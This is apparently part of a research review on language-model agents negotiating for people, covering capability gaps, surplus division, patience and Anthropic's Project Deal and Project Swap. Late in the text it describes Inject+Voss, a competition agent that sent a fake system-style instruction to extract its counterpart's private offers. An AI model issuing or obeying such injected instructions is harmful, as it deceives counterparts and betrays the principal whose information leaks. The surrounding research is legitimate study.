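Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee a Pareto improvement, which is a weaker claim than saying the counterpart usually loses. By the test given earlier, the weaker party loses only if its share shrinks proportionally more than the surplus grows. Whether it loses therefore depends on how much value weaker agents waste when they negotiate with each other.

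### How the exploitation index works

Zhang's Princeton thesis of April 2026, another version of the same study, gives the baselines for the exploitation index. When agents divide items or negotiate a treaty, the index compares outcomes with the Nash bargaining solution. For public projects, it uses Lindahl cost sharing, in which people contribute in proportion to how much they value a project.

Suppose a park costs 30 and is worth 40 to A and 20 to B. Under Lindahl cost sharing, A pays 20 and B pays 10, so A gains 20 and B gains 10. Under the Nash solution, A pays 25 and B pays 5, so each gains 15. If they agree that B will pay 8, B gains 2 more than the Lindahl baseline, but A gains 3 more than the Nash baseline. The index therefore doesn't mean quite the same thing in all three games.

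The two versions of the study also describe the games differently. In the thesis, signs of exploitation were strongest in item allocation and treaty bargaining, while the agents' main difficulty in the budgeting game was coordinating when money was scarce. The conference version reports that treaty bargaining remains more stable under capability gaps than the other two games, so the overall trend is better established than the ranking of the games.

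In the thesis's preliminary games with more than two agents, a capability advantage could persist and sometimes grow. Coalitions and focal points were part of the reason. Focal points are options that stand out enough for everyone to expect the others to choose them.

### What stronger models add to the joint gain

Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu used a single game in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* but measured in detail where the surplus went. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and both get nothing if they fail. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The joint gain is largest if the buyer orders exactly the average demand, which creates a surplus of about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low. Since a deal is always worthwhile, the Myerson–Satterthwaite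 theorem doesn't rule out full efficiency here.

The experiment used three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, sorted into tiers. The flagships were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. The baseline tier was GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-14B, all from earlier generations. The table shows the results when each model negotiated with a copy of itself. The last row gives the equilibrium for perfectly rational agents with the same information.

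| Tier | Surplus captured | Surplus left after the cost of delay | Average rounds | Deals in which someone lost money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91.0% | 65.4% | 2.75 | 19.2% |
| Mid-tier | 96.4% | 68.0% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Flagship | 98.9% | 65.3% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 96.4% | 1.25 | 0% |

Flagship agents found better contracts than baseline agents but took longer, which cancelled their entire advantage when delay reduced payoffs. The experiment's delay penalty was steep, with each extra round removing between 10% and 60% of a party's payoff, depending on its discount factor. Real agents can exchange offers in seconds, so the results without a delay penalty are probably closer to practice unless a person has to approve each offer.

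Most of these differences don't show up in the share of deals that close. Baseline agents reached agreement 96.8% of the time and flagships always did, but the gap is wider when deals that lost money are taken into account. *TERMS-Bench* also criticizes evaluations that rely on deal rates, because they don't show how an agent fails.

Most of the loss-making deals came from GPT-4o-mini, which made them in 36.2% of cases, and Qwen2.5-14B, which made them in 20.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash made them in 2.9%. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B answer without reasoning step by step, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and all six higher-tier models can reason before answering. The two models without reasoning are also the oldest, so Liang and Xu can't tell which difference explains the losses.

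The usual mistake was for the buyer to overestimate its revenue. Suppose a buyer with low demand orders 40 units at $56 each, which would earn a profit of $4 per unit if they all sold. Because demand varies, the buyer can expect to sell only about 36 of them, for roughly $2,160, which is about $80 less than it paid. These buyers were negotiating with copies of themselves, so a weak agent can lose its principal's money even when the other side is no stronger.

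*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used exercises from business-school negotiation courses. In one, a recruiter and a candidate negotiate several terms of a job without knowing how much the other values each term. The researchers compared 23 pairs of trained students with pairs of identical models, then repeated the model negotiations with extra software that made each agent track what the other side seemed to want and plan its next move. The table gives the joint gain as a percentage of the largest possible gain.

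| Pair | Without the extra software | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Students | 87.4% | – |
| Grok-3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash captured 98.7% of the surplus in the supply-chain game but only 75.4% in the job negotiation. In the supply-chain game, the agents mostly had to find one good quantity, and their instructions included the payoff formulas. In the job negotiation, they had to discover which terms mattered more to which side. Weak models waste more surplus when a deal is complicated, so stronger models have more room to improve on them.

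### When a stronger model faces a weaker one

Liang and Xu also paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini in both roles and compared the results with those of pairs of equal ability. This is the design recommended earlier for separating the effect of shared ability from that of a capability gap. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 37.9% | 35.2% |
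| **GPT-5-mini sells** | 52.3% | 41.9% |

When GPT-5.2 replaces GPT-5-mini as the seller, a GPT-5-mini buyer's share of the captured surplus falls from 41.9% to 35.2%. The captured surplus would have to grow by 19% for that buyer to break even, but it can grow by only about 6%, because two GPT-5-mini agents already capture about 94% of what is available. The buyer therefore ends up worse off in absolute terms, by about a sixth if the captured surplus stays the same. When GPT-5.2 replaces GPT-5-mini as the buyer instead, a GPT-5-mini seller's share falls from 58.1% to 47.7%, a drop that growth in the surplus also couldn't offset.

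The same arithmetic is more hopeful for complicated deals. If two weak agents capture only 75% of the possible gain and split it equally, each gets 37.5%. Replacing one of them with a stronger agent could raise the total by up to a third, to the full possible gain, and the weaker party would then be better off with any share above 37.5%. A capability gap is most dangerous to the weaker party when its deals were already nearly efficient, because a stronger agent can then add little value.

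If both sides start with GPT-5-mini and one upgrades to GPT-5.2, the other has a reason to follow. A seller facing a GPT-5.2 buyer gains 14.4 percentage points by upgrading too, but a buyer facing a GPT-5.2 seller gains only 2.7. GPT-5.2 earned more as a seller partly by holding out longer. It took an average of 2.46 rounds to reach a deal when selling to GPT-5-mini, compared with 2.03 when buying from it.

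The seller's model also mattered more than the buyer's in *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Nine models, none newer than early 2025, haggled over real products ranging from electronics to houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the best and worst buyers' average discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points, but with GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the choice of seller changed the discount by up to 14.9 points.

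To estimate how much using a weak agent costs, the researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three others as weak. They used the price that two DeepSeek-R1 agents agreed on as the fair baseline.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Payment compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2% |
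| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −7% |

A weak agent costs a buyer up to about 2% of the price. This figure understates the difference between agents, since GPT-3.5 got only half the discount that DeepSeek-R1 got from the same seller. The figures for sellers also understate the damage. Zhu, Sun and colleagues describe a seller with GPT-3.5 as earning 14% less, but this is a fall in revenue. If the seller's costs were 80% of the baseline price, that fall would cut profit by about 70%.

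The average payment was above $1.2 million in every pairing, so the most expensive properties dominate the last column. The comparison covers only 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, which excludes losses from failed deals. Because the baseline is a pair of strong agents, the comparison shows what a principal loses by keeping a weak agent after the other side has upgraded, but not whether that principal was better off when both sides had weak agents.

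Weak agents were also more likely to break their principals' limits. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget 11.8% of the time as a buyer and sold below cost 7.9% of the time as a seller, compared with 1.7% and 0.5% for DeepSeek-R1. These losses may have little to do with the opponent's skill, and a simple check on the final price would catch them.

In a tournament among six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models got better prices both as buyers and as sellers. They also did better against DeepSeek-R1. These results support the view that capability gaps cause some of the differences in outcomes, because models from one family have more in common than models from different companies.

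People can also be the weaker party. In *PieArena*, students bargained with GPT-5 over the price of a property and over a job offer. Just before the job negotiation, they had a lesson on trading one issue against another. Zhu, Cui and colleagues report that GPT-5 matched or exceeded the human baseline.

*Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (Newsroom America, December 2026) reported that Yale researchers had examined which of five leading models comes out ahead, but it didn't name the models or the winner. The study is very probably the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues described above, because the numbers match and Bergemann works at Yale. In that tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash's payoff fell when it bought from o3. This is a third case, after the two GPT pairings, in which facing a stronger model left the weaker side worse off in absolute terms.

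### Capability rank and provider identity

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, stronger agents got better prices for their users, but all the models came from the Claude family. Between models from different companies, a higher rank is a much less reliable advantage. Liang and Xu paired the three flagship models in every combination, and the table gives the buyer's share.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
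|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro sells** | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| **Qwen3-Max sells** | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Qwen3-Max gets the largest share as a buyer and the smallest as a seller, whichever model it faces. A single scale of bargaining ability can't explain this, because a weaker model should do badly in both roles.

Liang and Xu call Gemini 3 Pro the strongest model in mixed pairings, partly because it averaged 66.7% as a buyer, while Qwen3-Max averaged about 60%. But of the two averages, only Gemini's includes purchases from Qwen3-Max, by far the softest seller. When both models bought from GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max did slightly better than Gemini.

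The models' written reasoning suggests how these differences arise. Gemini opened by claiming between 82% and 92% of the surplus. GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and covering its costs. As a seller, Qwen3-Max tended to add a margin to its own costs, which gives away a lot of the surplus when the buyer would pay far more than the product costs to make.

These habits don't depend entirely on persuasive language. When the agents could exchange only numbers, the providers ranked in the same order, but some models' results changed a great deal. In pairs of GPT-5-mini agents, for example, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% without messages.

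Averaged over equal pairs from each provider, buyers got 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. But Alibaba's own models ranged from 53% to 91%, a wider spread than the gap between any two providers. The provider is therefore only a rough guide to a model's negotiating habits, which can change from one model to the next. The experiment can't show which part of a company's training produces these habits.

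This causes a problem for rankings such as the one in *PieArena*. Zhu, Cui and colleagues gave each model one skill score, θ. Before adjusting for the exercise, the roles and who speaks first, their formula predicts that model A's share against model B will be

1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

A skill advantage of 0.5 gives A 62% of the joint gain. The adjustment for roles is the same for every model, so a model that buys well but sells badly would get a middling score that doesn't match its skill in either role.

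A high score may also reflect skill at claiming value rather than creating it. *PieArena* puts Claude Opus 4.5 among the leading models when different models compete over deals with several issues. But in the job negotiation described above, two copies of it created less value than the student pairs. The exercises differed, so the comparison is imperfect.

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) found only a weak correlation of 0.37 between a model's size and its payoff across strategic games, so size accounts for about 14% of the variation. Models also differed in disposition, such as how often they refused to swerve in Chicken. Size is an imperfect measure of capability, so the weak correlation doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' results, but it suggests that a principal who chooses a model by size alone may not get the best payoff.

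A principal can change some of these habits with instructions. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a competition in which people from over 40 countries wrote instructions for agents that then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. One contestant told an agent to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it claimed little value. Another contestant told an agent to behave like a therapist but to use what it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. This agent did well at both creating and claiming value, and it left its counterparts feeling good about the negotiation.

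A friendly manner doesn't prove that an offer is generous. It is also unclear how far instructions can make up for a weak model. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) re-ran a small book-trading market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

### Patience and other sources of leverage

The agents in the supply-chain game knew both sides' discount factors, which shifted the division in the direction Rubinstein's model predicts, but by less. With a discount factor of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, the equilibrium gives the buyer about 13% of the surplus, but buyers got 40%. When the seller was the less patient side, buyers got 71% instead of the predicted 91%. All nine language models divided the surplus more equally than the equilibrium does, which helped the less patient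 side.

Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share, compared with 8% for capability. The factors in their design together explain only 15% of the total variation, so patience explains about 14% of the total and capability about 1%.

The small figure for capability is not very surprising, because the calculation uses only pairs of identical models. Replacing both agents with stronger ones gives neither an advantage, so capability had little chance to affect the division. In the unequal GPT pairings, changing which side had the stronger model moved the buyer's share by 17 percentage points. Patience still mattered more in these pairings, with a range of about 40 points.

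A principal can tell the agent that he is more or less patient than he is. Liang and Xu looked for the stated discount factor that would have earned each principal the most. When the true factor was 0.9, sellers did best on average by telling their agents the truth, whichever of the nine models they used. Buyers did better with five of the models when they made the agent less patient than they were. When the true factor was 0.7, sellers did better with seven of the nine models by stating 0.9.

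These gains may be hard to repeat, because the researchers chose the best settings from the same results they used to measure the gains. They also gave both agents the discount factors as facts. In a real negotiation, a counterpart would have little reason to believe a claim to be patient, especially if it knew that principals could choose any discount factor.

Models don't always respond to leverage so sensibly. In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), four small OpenAI models negotiated the price of a house with copies of themselves. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People given the same task typically settled at $230,000, an equal split. Two of the models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the full $10,000 of gains from the deal.

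The researchers then changed each side's outside option and time pressure. When given a description of the house and the market, GPT-4o-mini had a median price of $225,000 in all six scenarios, even when the seller was in the stronger position. The median for GPT-4.1-nano stayed between $233,800 and $235,000. With the reasoning model o4-mini, the side with more leverage got the worse deal. The median price was $226,300 when the seller was strong and $235,000 when the buyer was strong.

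Perhaps the supply-chain agents used their leverage better because their instructions included a formula showing what each round of delay would cost. Shah and colleagues also claim that better models don't negotiate better. Four small models from one company are too few to support that, and since each model negotiated only against itself, the experiment doesn't test what happens when the two sides differ in capability.

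*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* reports that agents told about a counterpart's preferences described those preferences accurately early in their reasoning, but didn't reliably get better deals. Similarly, the untrained agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* did worse when they knew the other side's limit. Current models may therefore exploit counterparts less than their understanding would allow, but training could change that, as it did for the used-car sellers.

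### Do the two large studies conflict?

Liang and Xu agree with Zhang and colleagues that more capable models waste less of the joint gain, but they seem to disagree about how the gain is divided. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger agents extract more from weaker ones, whereas Liang and Xu concluded that capability increases the value created, while patience determines how it is divided.

Much of this disagreement arises because the studies compare different things. Liang and Xu's conclusion about patience is based on pairs of identical models, which have no capability gap. When they paired GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini, the stronger model took a larger share in both roles, as Zhang and colleagues would predict.

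The results across providers are harder to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues rated all their models on one scale, while Liang and Xu ranked models in tiers only within each company, so the flagships Qwen3-Max, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro may not be equally capable. A difference in general ability could explain why Qwen3-Max sold badly but not why it bought so well, so behavior specific to the provider or role must still matter.

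Both findings can be true, because the trend across 30 models is an average and individual pairings can depart from it by a lot. Someone choosing between two models from the same family can reasonably expect the stronger one to get better terms, but anyone comparing models from different companies should test them in the role they will play, against the counterparts they are likely to meet.

The two studies also use different standards to judge the division. In the supply-chain game, both outside options are zero and the parties can split the profit however they like, so the Nash solution gives each half. Liang and Xu's equilibrium gives a very impatient buyer only 13%. A buyer who gets 40% therefore gets less than its fair share by the Nash standard but about three times its equilibrium share. The Nash standard is more useful for judging fairness, and the equilibrium is more useful for judging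 whether the seller's agent used its bargaining advantage.

A study could separate the effects of capability and provider by recording both for every pairing, using a common capability score. It would need many models from each company, and the models in each pair would need to play both roles.

### Whether more reasoning helps

Hammond and colleagues expected that principals who pay for more computing while their agents run might get better negotiators. So far there is little evidence of this among models that already reason. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of tokens (the small units of text that models process) an agent could use for reasoning, and found that higher limits didn't reliably improve its results.

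Liang and Xu ran GPT-5.2 with low, medium and high reasoning effort. With more effort, the agents settled in fewer rounds and lost less to delay. The deal rate, the surplus before losses from delay and the buyer's share did not change significantly. Both agents always had the same setting, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one side reasons more.

What an agent reasons about may matter more than how long it reasons. NegoMate, the overall winner of the competition described by MIT Sloan, prepared before each negotiation, as its creator had told it to. It worked out its goals, judged how important each issue was and decided when it would walk away.

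*PieArena*'s extra software also gives an agent specific questions to answer, and it helped weaker models most. It raised the joint gain between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 from 80% to 90%, but made no detectable difference for GPT-5. When models competed over multi-issue deals, it moved ERNIE 4.5 from twelfth place to seventh. A principal who can't afford the strongest model may therefore gain more from making a weaker one prepare properly than from paying for it to think longer.

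## People represented by stronger and weaker agents

In most of the experiments so far, researchers invented the principals and decided what each deal was worth to them. Real people can't always say exactly what they want, and they may misjudge how well their agent did. In *Project Deal*, which Anthropic ran in December 2025 and published in April 2026, agents bargained on behalf of 69 of the company's employees over real belongings.

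### Project Deal

Claude, Anthropic's language model, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into each agent's instructions. Everyone had a budget of $100 and afterwards received a gift card for that amount, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

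Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know about this difference, and they learned which market was real only after answering a survey about all four. The real one was an all-Opus market, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to hand over the goods.

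The table shows how much difference it made to be represented by Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the model made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
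| Price received as a seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The price effects come from comparing sales of the same item in different markets. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and for $65 when Opus did.

The price effects were roughly a fifth of the median price of $12. That slightly overstates them, because expensive items can pull up an average effect. They were about 12% to 13% of the average price, $20.05.

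Anthropic estimates the effects of the seller's model and the buyer's model on the price separately. Adding the two effects gives the expected price difference between each pairing and a sale between two Haiku agents.

| | Haiku buys | Opus buys |
|---|---|---|
| **Haiku sells** | $0 | −$2.45 |
| **Opus sells** | +$2.68 | +$0.23 |

If both sides upgrade, their advantages almost cancel out, much as in Dafoe and colleagues' chess example. If only the seller upgrades, the buyer pays $2.68 more for the same item than if neither side had upgraded. The gap in the raw averages is larger, with Opus sellers getting $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but part of it may be because those pairs traded different items.

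A higher price only moves money from buyer to seller. The joint gain depends on whether items reach people who value them more than their owners do, and it isn't clear that Opus helped that happen. An item can sell only once, so an Opus agent's extra deal may be one that another agent lost. The real market, where every agent was Opus, closed 186 deals. The other three markets averaged about 199, although one of those was also all Opus.

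The extra deals also seem to have been mostly purchases. People listed about eight items each, so a 6.6-percentage-point increase in the chance of selling each one adds only about half a sale per person. The remaining one and a half deals must have been purchases. Extra purchases benefit people only if they want what their agents buy, and one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

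### Whether people noticed

Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average rating was 4.05 for Opus agents' deals and 4.06 for Haiku agents' deals. Participants also ranked the bundles of goods they had bought and sold in each market. Of the 28 who had used Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 the Haiku bundle.

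These results fit Anthropic's conclusion, but the sample is too small to establish it. With 28 people, the result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred the Opus bundle, and 17 did. If 61% of all users preferred the stronger agent's results, as in this sample, a survey of this size would fail to detect that preference more than four times in five. The satisfaction ratings are also imprecise. They are compatible with Opus users being anywhere from about 0.3 points less satisfied than Haiku users to 0.7 points more satisfied.

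The fairness ratings could also hide real differences. If one end of the scale means the deal favored the buyer and the other means it favored the seller, ratings of unfairly high and unfairly low prices can cancel out. Opus agents could then get unfairly good terms in both roles and still have an average rating of 4.

Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, suggests that people could see the deal they got but not the deal they might have got. That would be a good explanation for an ordinary user, who sees only one outcome, but it fits Project Deal less well because participants saw their results from all four markets before ranking them.

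Perhaps the price differences were too small for people to notice. The average person made about three sales and three purchases in each market, so Opus's better prices were worth around $15 in total. Someone who wanted a bike might reasonably rank a Haiku bundle that included one above an Opus bundle that was $15 cheaper. Anthropic calls Opus users' results "objectively better", but it measured prices and numbers of deals, not how much people benefited from them.

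The participants were also an unusual group, since they were volunteers trading cheap goods with colleagues at Anthropic, the company that made the agents. Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive. Nearly half of those it asked said they would pay for such a service. Both models came from one developer, so the experiment can't show whether greater capability would be as reliable an advantage between models from different providers. Liang and Xu found large differences in bargaining habits between providers. Anthropic also warns that Opus may have found better trading opportunities, which would make its effect on prices look larger than it was.

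None of the markets had only Haiku agents. The estimates therefore show what a person loses by having the weaker agent when others have the stronger one, but not whether Haiku users would have been better off if nobody had Opus.

### What agents don't know about their users

Agents also need to understand what people want, since better haggling would not have prevented the purchase of a second snowboard. *Project Swap*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, looked more closely at how well they do this. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a five-minute chat with Claude about their tastes. Their agents then pitched, haggled and made deals with one another to get everyone a book they would enjoy.

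Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared these rankings with the agents'. On average, an agent put two books in the same order as its participant 61% of the time. That is about 27 of the 45 possible pairs, compared with 22 or 23 expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this accuracy surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

Agents that are right about their users' preferences 61% of the time can still make many bad swaps. Suppose two agents exchange books because each believes its user will prefer the other's book. If each belief has a 61% chance of being right, independently of the other, both users gain in 37% of swaps, one gains and the other loses in 48%, and both lose in 15%. Real swaps would probably go better than this, because agents can look for books that differ a lot in their appeal to a user, and these are presumably easier to rank.

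The swap can leave both users worse off even though both agents see it as a Pareto improvement. Most of the efficiency figures reported earlier leave out this kind of loss because the researchers told the agents exactly what each outcome was worth. A pair of agents could capture nearly all of the surplus described in their instructions and still disappoint their users.

According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the participants. In the re-runs, an agent's model affected its negotiating outcomes more than its instructions did. A stronger model may therefore get a better deal for its own user without adding much to the total gain, which depends on each book reaching someone who wants to read it. If agents don't know who wants which book, interviewing participants for longer could increase the total gain more than using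 a better negotiator.

### How much the instructions matter

Participants in Project Deal asked their agents to behave in very different ways. One wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice, not as a haggler. Another wanted his agent to bargain hard and start with very low offers. One agent negotiated throughout as an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, as its user had asked, which shows that the agents could follow instructions.

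Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Sellers who had asked for it got about $6 more per item sold than other sellers, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and wasn't statistically significant. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay significantly less than other buyers.

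Whether to adjust for the asking price depends on why aggressive sellers asked for more. If they owned better things, the adjustment is right. If they asked more for similar things, the higher price was part of bargaining hard, and adjusting for it removes some of the effect being measured.

Anthropic concluded from Project Deal that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. The experiment is good evidence that the model matters, but it is weak evidence that instructions don't, because its design made the model's effect much easier to detect. Many people had Opus in one market and Haiku in another, but each person gave only one set of instructions, so Anthropic had to measure the effect of instructions by comparing different people with different belongings. It estimated that aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more, but the data are compatible with anything from about $3 less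 to more than $4 more, a range that includes the $2.45 that buyers saved by having Opus. For the chance of selling an item, the estimated effect of aggressive instructions was 5.2 percentage points, close to the 6.6 points for Opus, and neither was statistically significant.

Project Swap is a better test because Anthropic could rerun the same market with different instructions. But Anthropic chose those instructions itself. The result depends on how much the instructions differed, and skilled users might have written better ones.

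Instructions strongly affected how agents performed in the competition described earlier, which involved over 180,000 negotiations and whose results Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and their co-authors published in *PNAS*. GlobeNewswire (2026) reports that warm agents consistently outperformed cold and ruthless ones, such as the one that others kept walking away from. The researchers defined warmth as being friendly and sympathetic and showing an understanding of the other side's needs.

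Vaccaro compared this with Robert Axelrod's tournaments around 1980, in which "nice" strategies succeeded in the prisoner's dilemma. The comparison is somewhat loose, because a nice strategy gives up the chance to gain by defecting first, while the agent that behaved like a therapist used its sympathy to get as much as it could from the deal.

Another successful agent, Inject+Voss, used a technique called prompt injection to trick its counterparts into revealing private information. It sent a message, disguised as an instruction from the system running the negotiation, that asked the other agent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and promised that the answer would stay hidden. Inject+Voss used the answers to claim a large share of the value. This brought it close to the case described earlier, in which a seller who knows the buyer's reservation price can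 take the entire surplus. A clever principal can therefore gain a lot from a few sentences, even if the underlying model is no stronger.

Alex Imas, Lee and Misra also found in 2025 that differences between principals carry over into results. In their experimental marketplace, people wrote the prompts for the agents that negotiated for them, and people's demographic characteristics and prompting strategies affected how well their agents did. Anthropic acknowledges that its own result is in some tension with this finding. If that finding holds more widely, people using the same model would still not have equally good negotiators. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that outcomes varied more when agents negotiated than when people negotiated directly, although agents might be expected to even out differences in people's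 bargaining skills.

Differences between the experiments could explain much of the disagreement. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed people, which gave everyone the same help in saying what they wanted. People who would have written poor prompts may therefore have done nearly as well as those who would have written good ones. Imas and colleagues' participants had to write their own prompts, so differences in skill could affect the results more.

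Project Deal also tested only the effect of asking for aggression, but a good prompt need not be more aggressive than a bad one. Comparing aggressive and friendly users would miss the kind of careful preparation that won NegoMate the competition. It could also miss an effect of toughness if some tough agents got better prices while others put buyers off.

The opportunities for bargaining also differed. Most items in Project Deal were cheap, and agents mainly had to settle the price. Some of the competition's negotiations covered contracts with several terms, where a sympathetic agent could learn what the other side cared about and find a better deal for both. An agent in Project Deal could also look for another buyer when a sale fell through, so being unpleasant hurt its chances of a deal less than it would with only one possible partner. The contestants were trying to win, while Anthropic's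 employees knew they would have to face their colleagues afterwards.

All of this is speculative, because none of these experiments changed one such condition while holding the others fixed. Researchers could test this by giving the prompts that people wrote for themselves to agents that use the same model and sell the same goods. They could then change the model and see whether the ranking of the prompts stayed the same.

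### People at the table

Qian and colleagues compared agents with people who bargained for themselves. They recruited 216 people to play a trading game in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips in each of two, three or four colours. Every player valued a green chip at $0.50, but each had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. Players took turns proposing trades and kept their gains as real money.

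The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and to groups of Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game that use the trades other players accept and refuse to estimate how much those players value their chips. The language models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. The Bayesian agents captured 74% to 80% of the largest possible gain. People and GPT-4o captured 54% to 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro captured 42% to 45%.

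If A values a blue chip at $0.20 and B values it at $0.90, moving it from A to B adds $0.70 to their combined value. People and GPT-4o created similar total value through such trades, but in different ways. People tended to ask for about as many chips as they gave, while the language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one.

| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Joint gain |
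|---|---|---|---|
| A gives three blue chips for three green ones | $0.90 | $1.20 | $2.10 |
| A gives three blue chips for one green one | −$0.10 | $2.20 | $2.10 |

The joint gain is the same in both trades because the green chips work like money. An overly generous agent can therefore look as efficient as a fair one if researchers measure only that total.

Every group in the experiment contained only one kind of player, so a model that gave too much in one trade could get too much in another. Against a harder bargainer, it might keep giving too much and not get it back. The Bayesian agents' results might also not hold in mixed groups. These agents often asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players accepted any trade that left them with a gain, but people sometimes refuse a profitable trade if they think it is unfair.

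In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people bargain directly with a model. In March 2026, they recruited 78 participants at the University of Osaka to divide 100 points in a shorter version of Rubinstein's game. The first player proposed a split in rounds one and three, and the second player proposed in round two. If the players hadn't agreed by the end of round three, both got nothing. Waiting a round cut the first player's payoff to 60% and the second player's to 40%.

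Players who cared only about their own points would settle immediately on a very unequal split. In round three, the first player could take everything, so in round two the second player would have to offer 60 and keep 40. Those 40 points would be worth 16 to the second player in round one, so the first player would start by offering 16.

A third of the participants bargained with other people and a third with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The rest also bargained with GPT-5.4, but the points it won could become another participant's pay. In the table, an offer is unfair if it gives the responder less than 50.

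| | Facing a person | Facing GPT-5.4 | Facing GPT-5.4 whose points could go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits among 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Unfair opening offers that participants accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Negotiations that ended without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

People offered GPT-5.4 slightly less than they offered each other, but still much more than 16. They accepted unfair offers from people and from GPT-5.4 about equally often. Negotiations that included the model broke down less often than those between people, but the average round in which they ended didn't differ significantly.

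GPT-5.4 didn't use its full bargaining power when it went first. It offered exactly 40 points in 253 of its 260 opening offers. That left 10 points more for itself than an equal split would, but it was still much more generous than the 16 points a purely selfish opponent would have offered.

The model also refused about a sixth of the opening offers it received. In 40 of these 41 cases, it then proposed a split that would leave it with less, after the loss from delay, than the offer it had refused. On average it asked to keep about 41 or 42 points, which were worth about 17 by then. People who refuse unfair offers also give up money, but a reputation for refusing can protect them from exploitation. If the other side doesn't expect an agent to refuse, however, the refusal just costs the agent's principal money.

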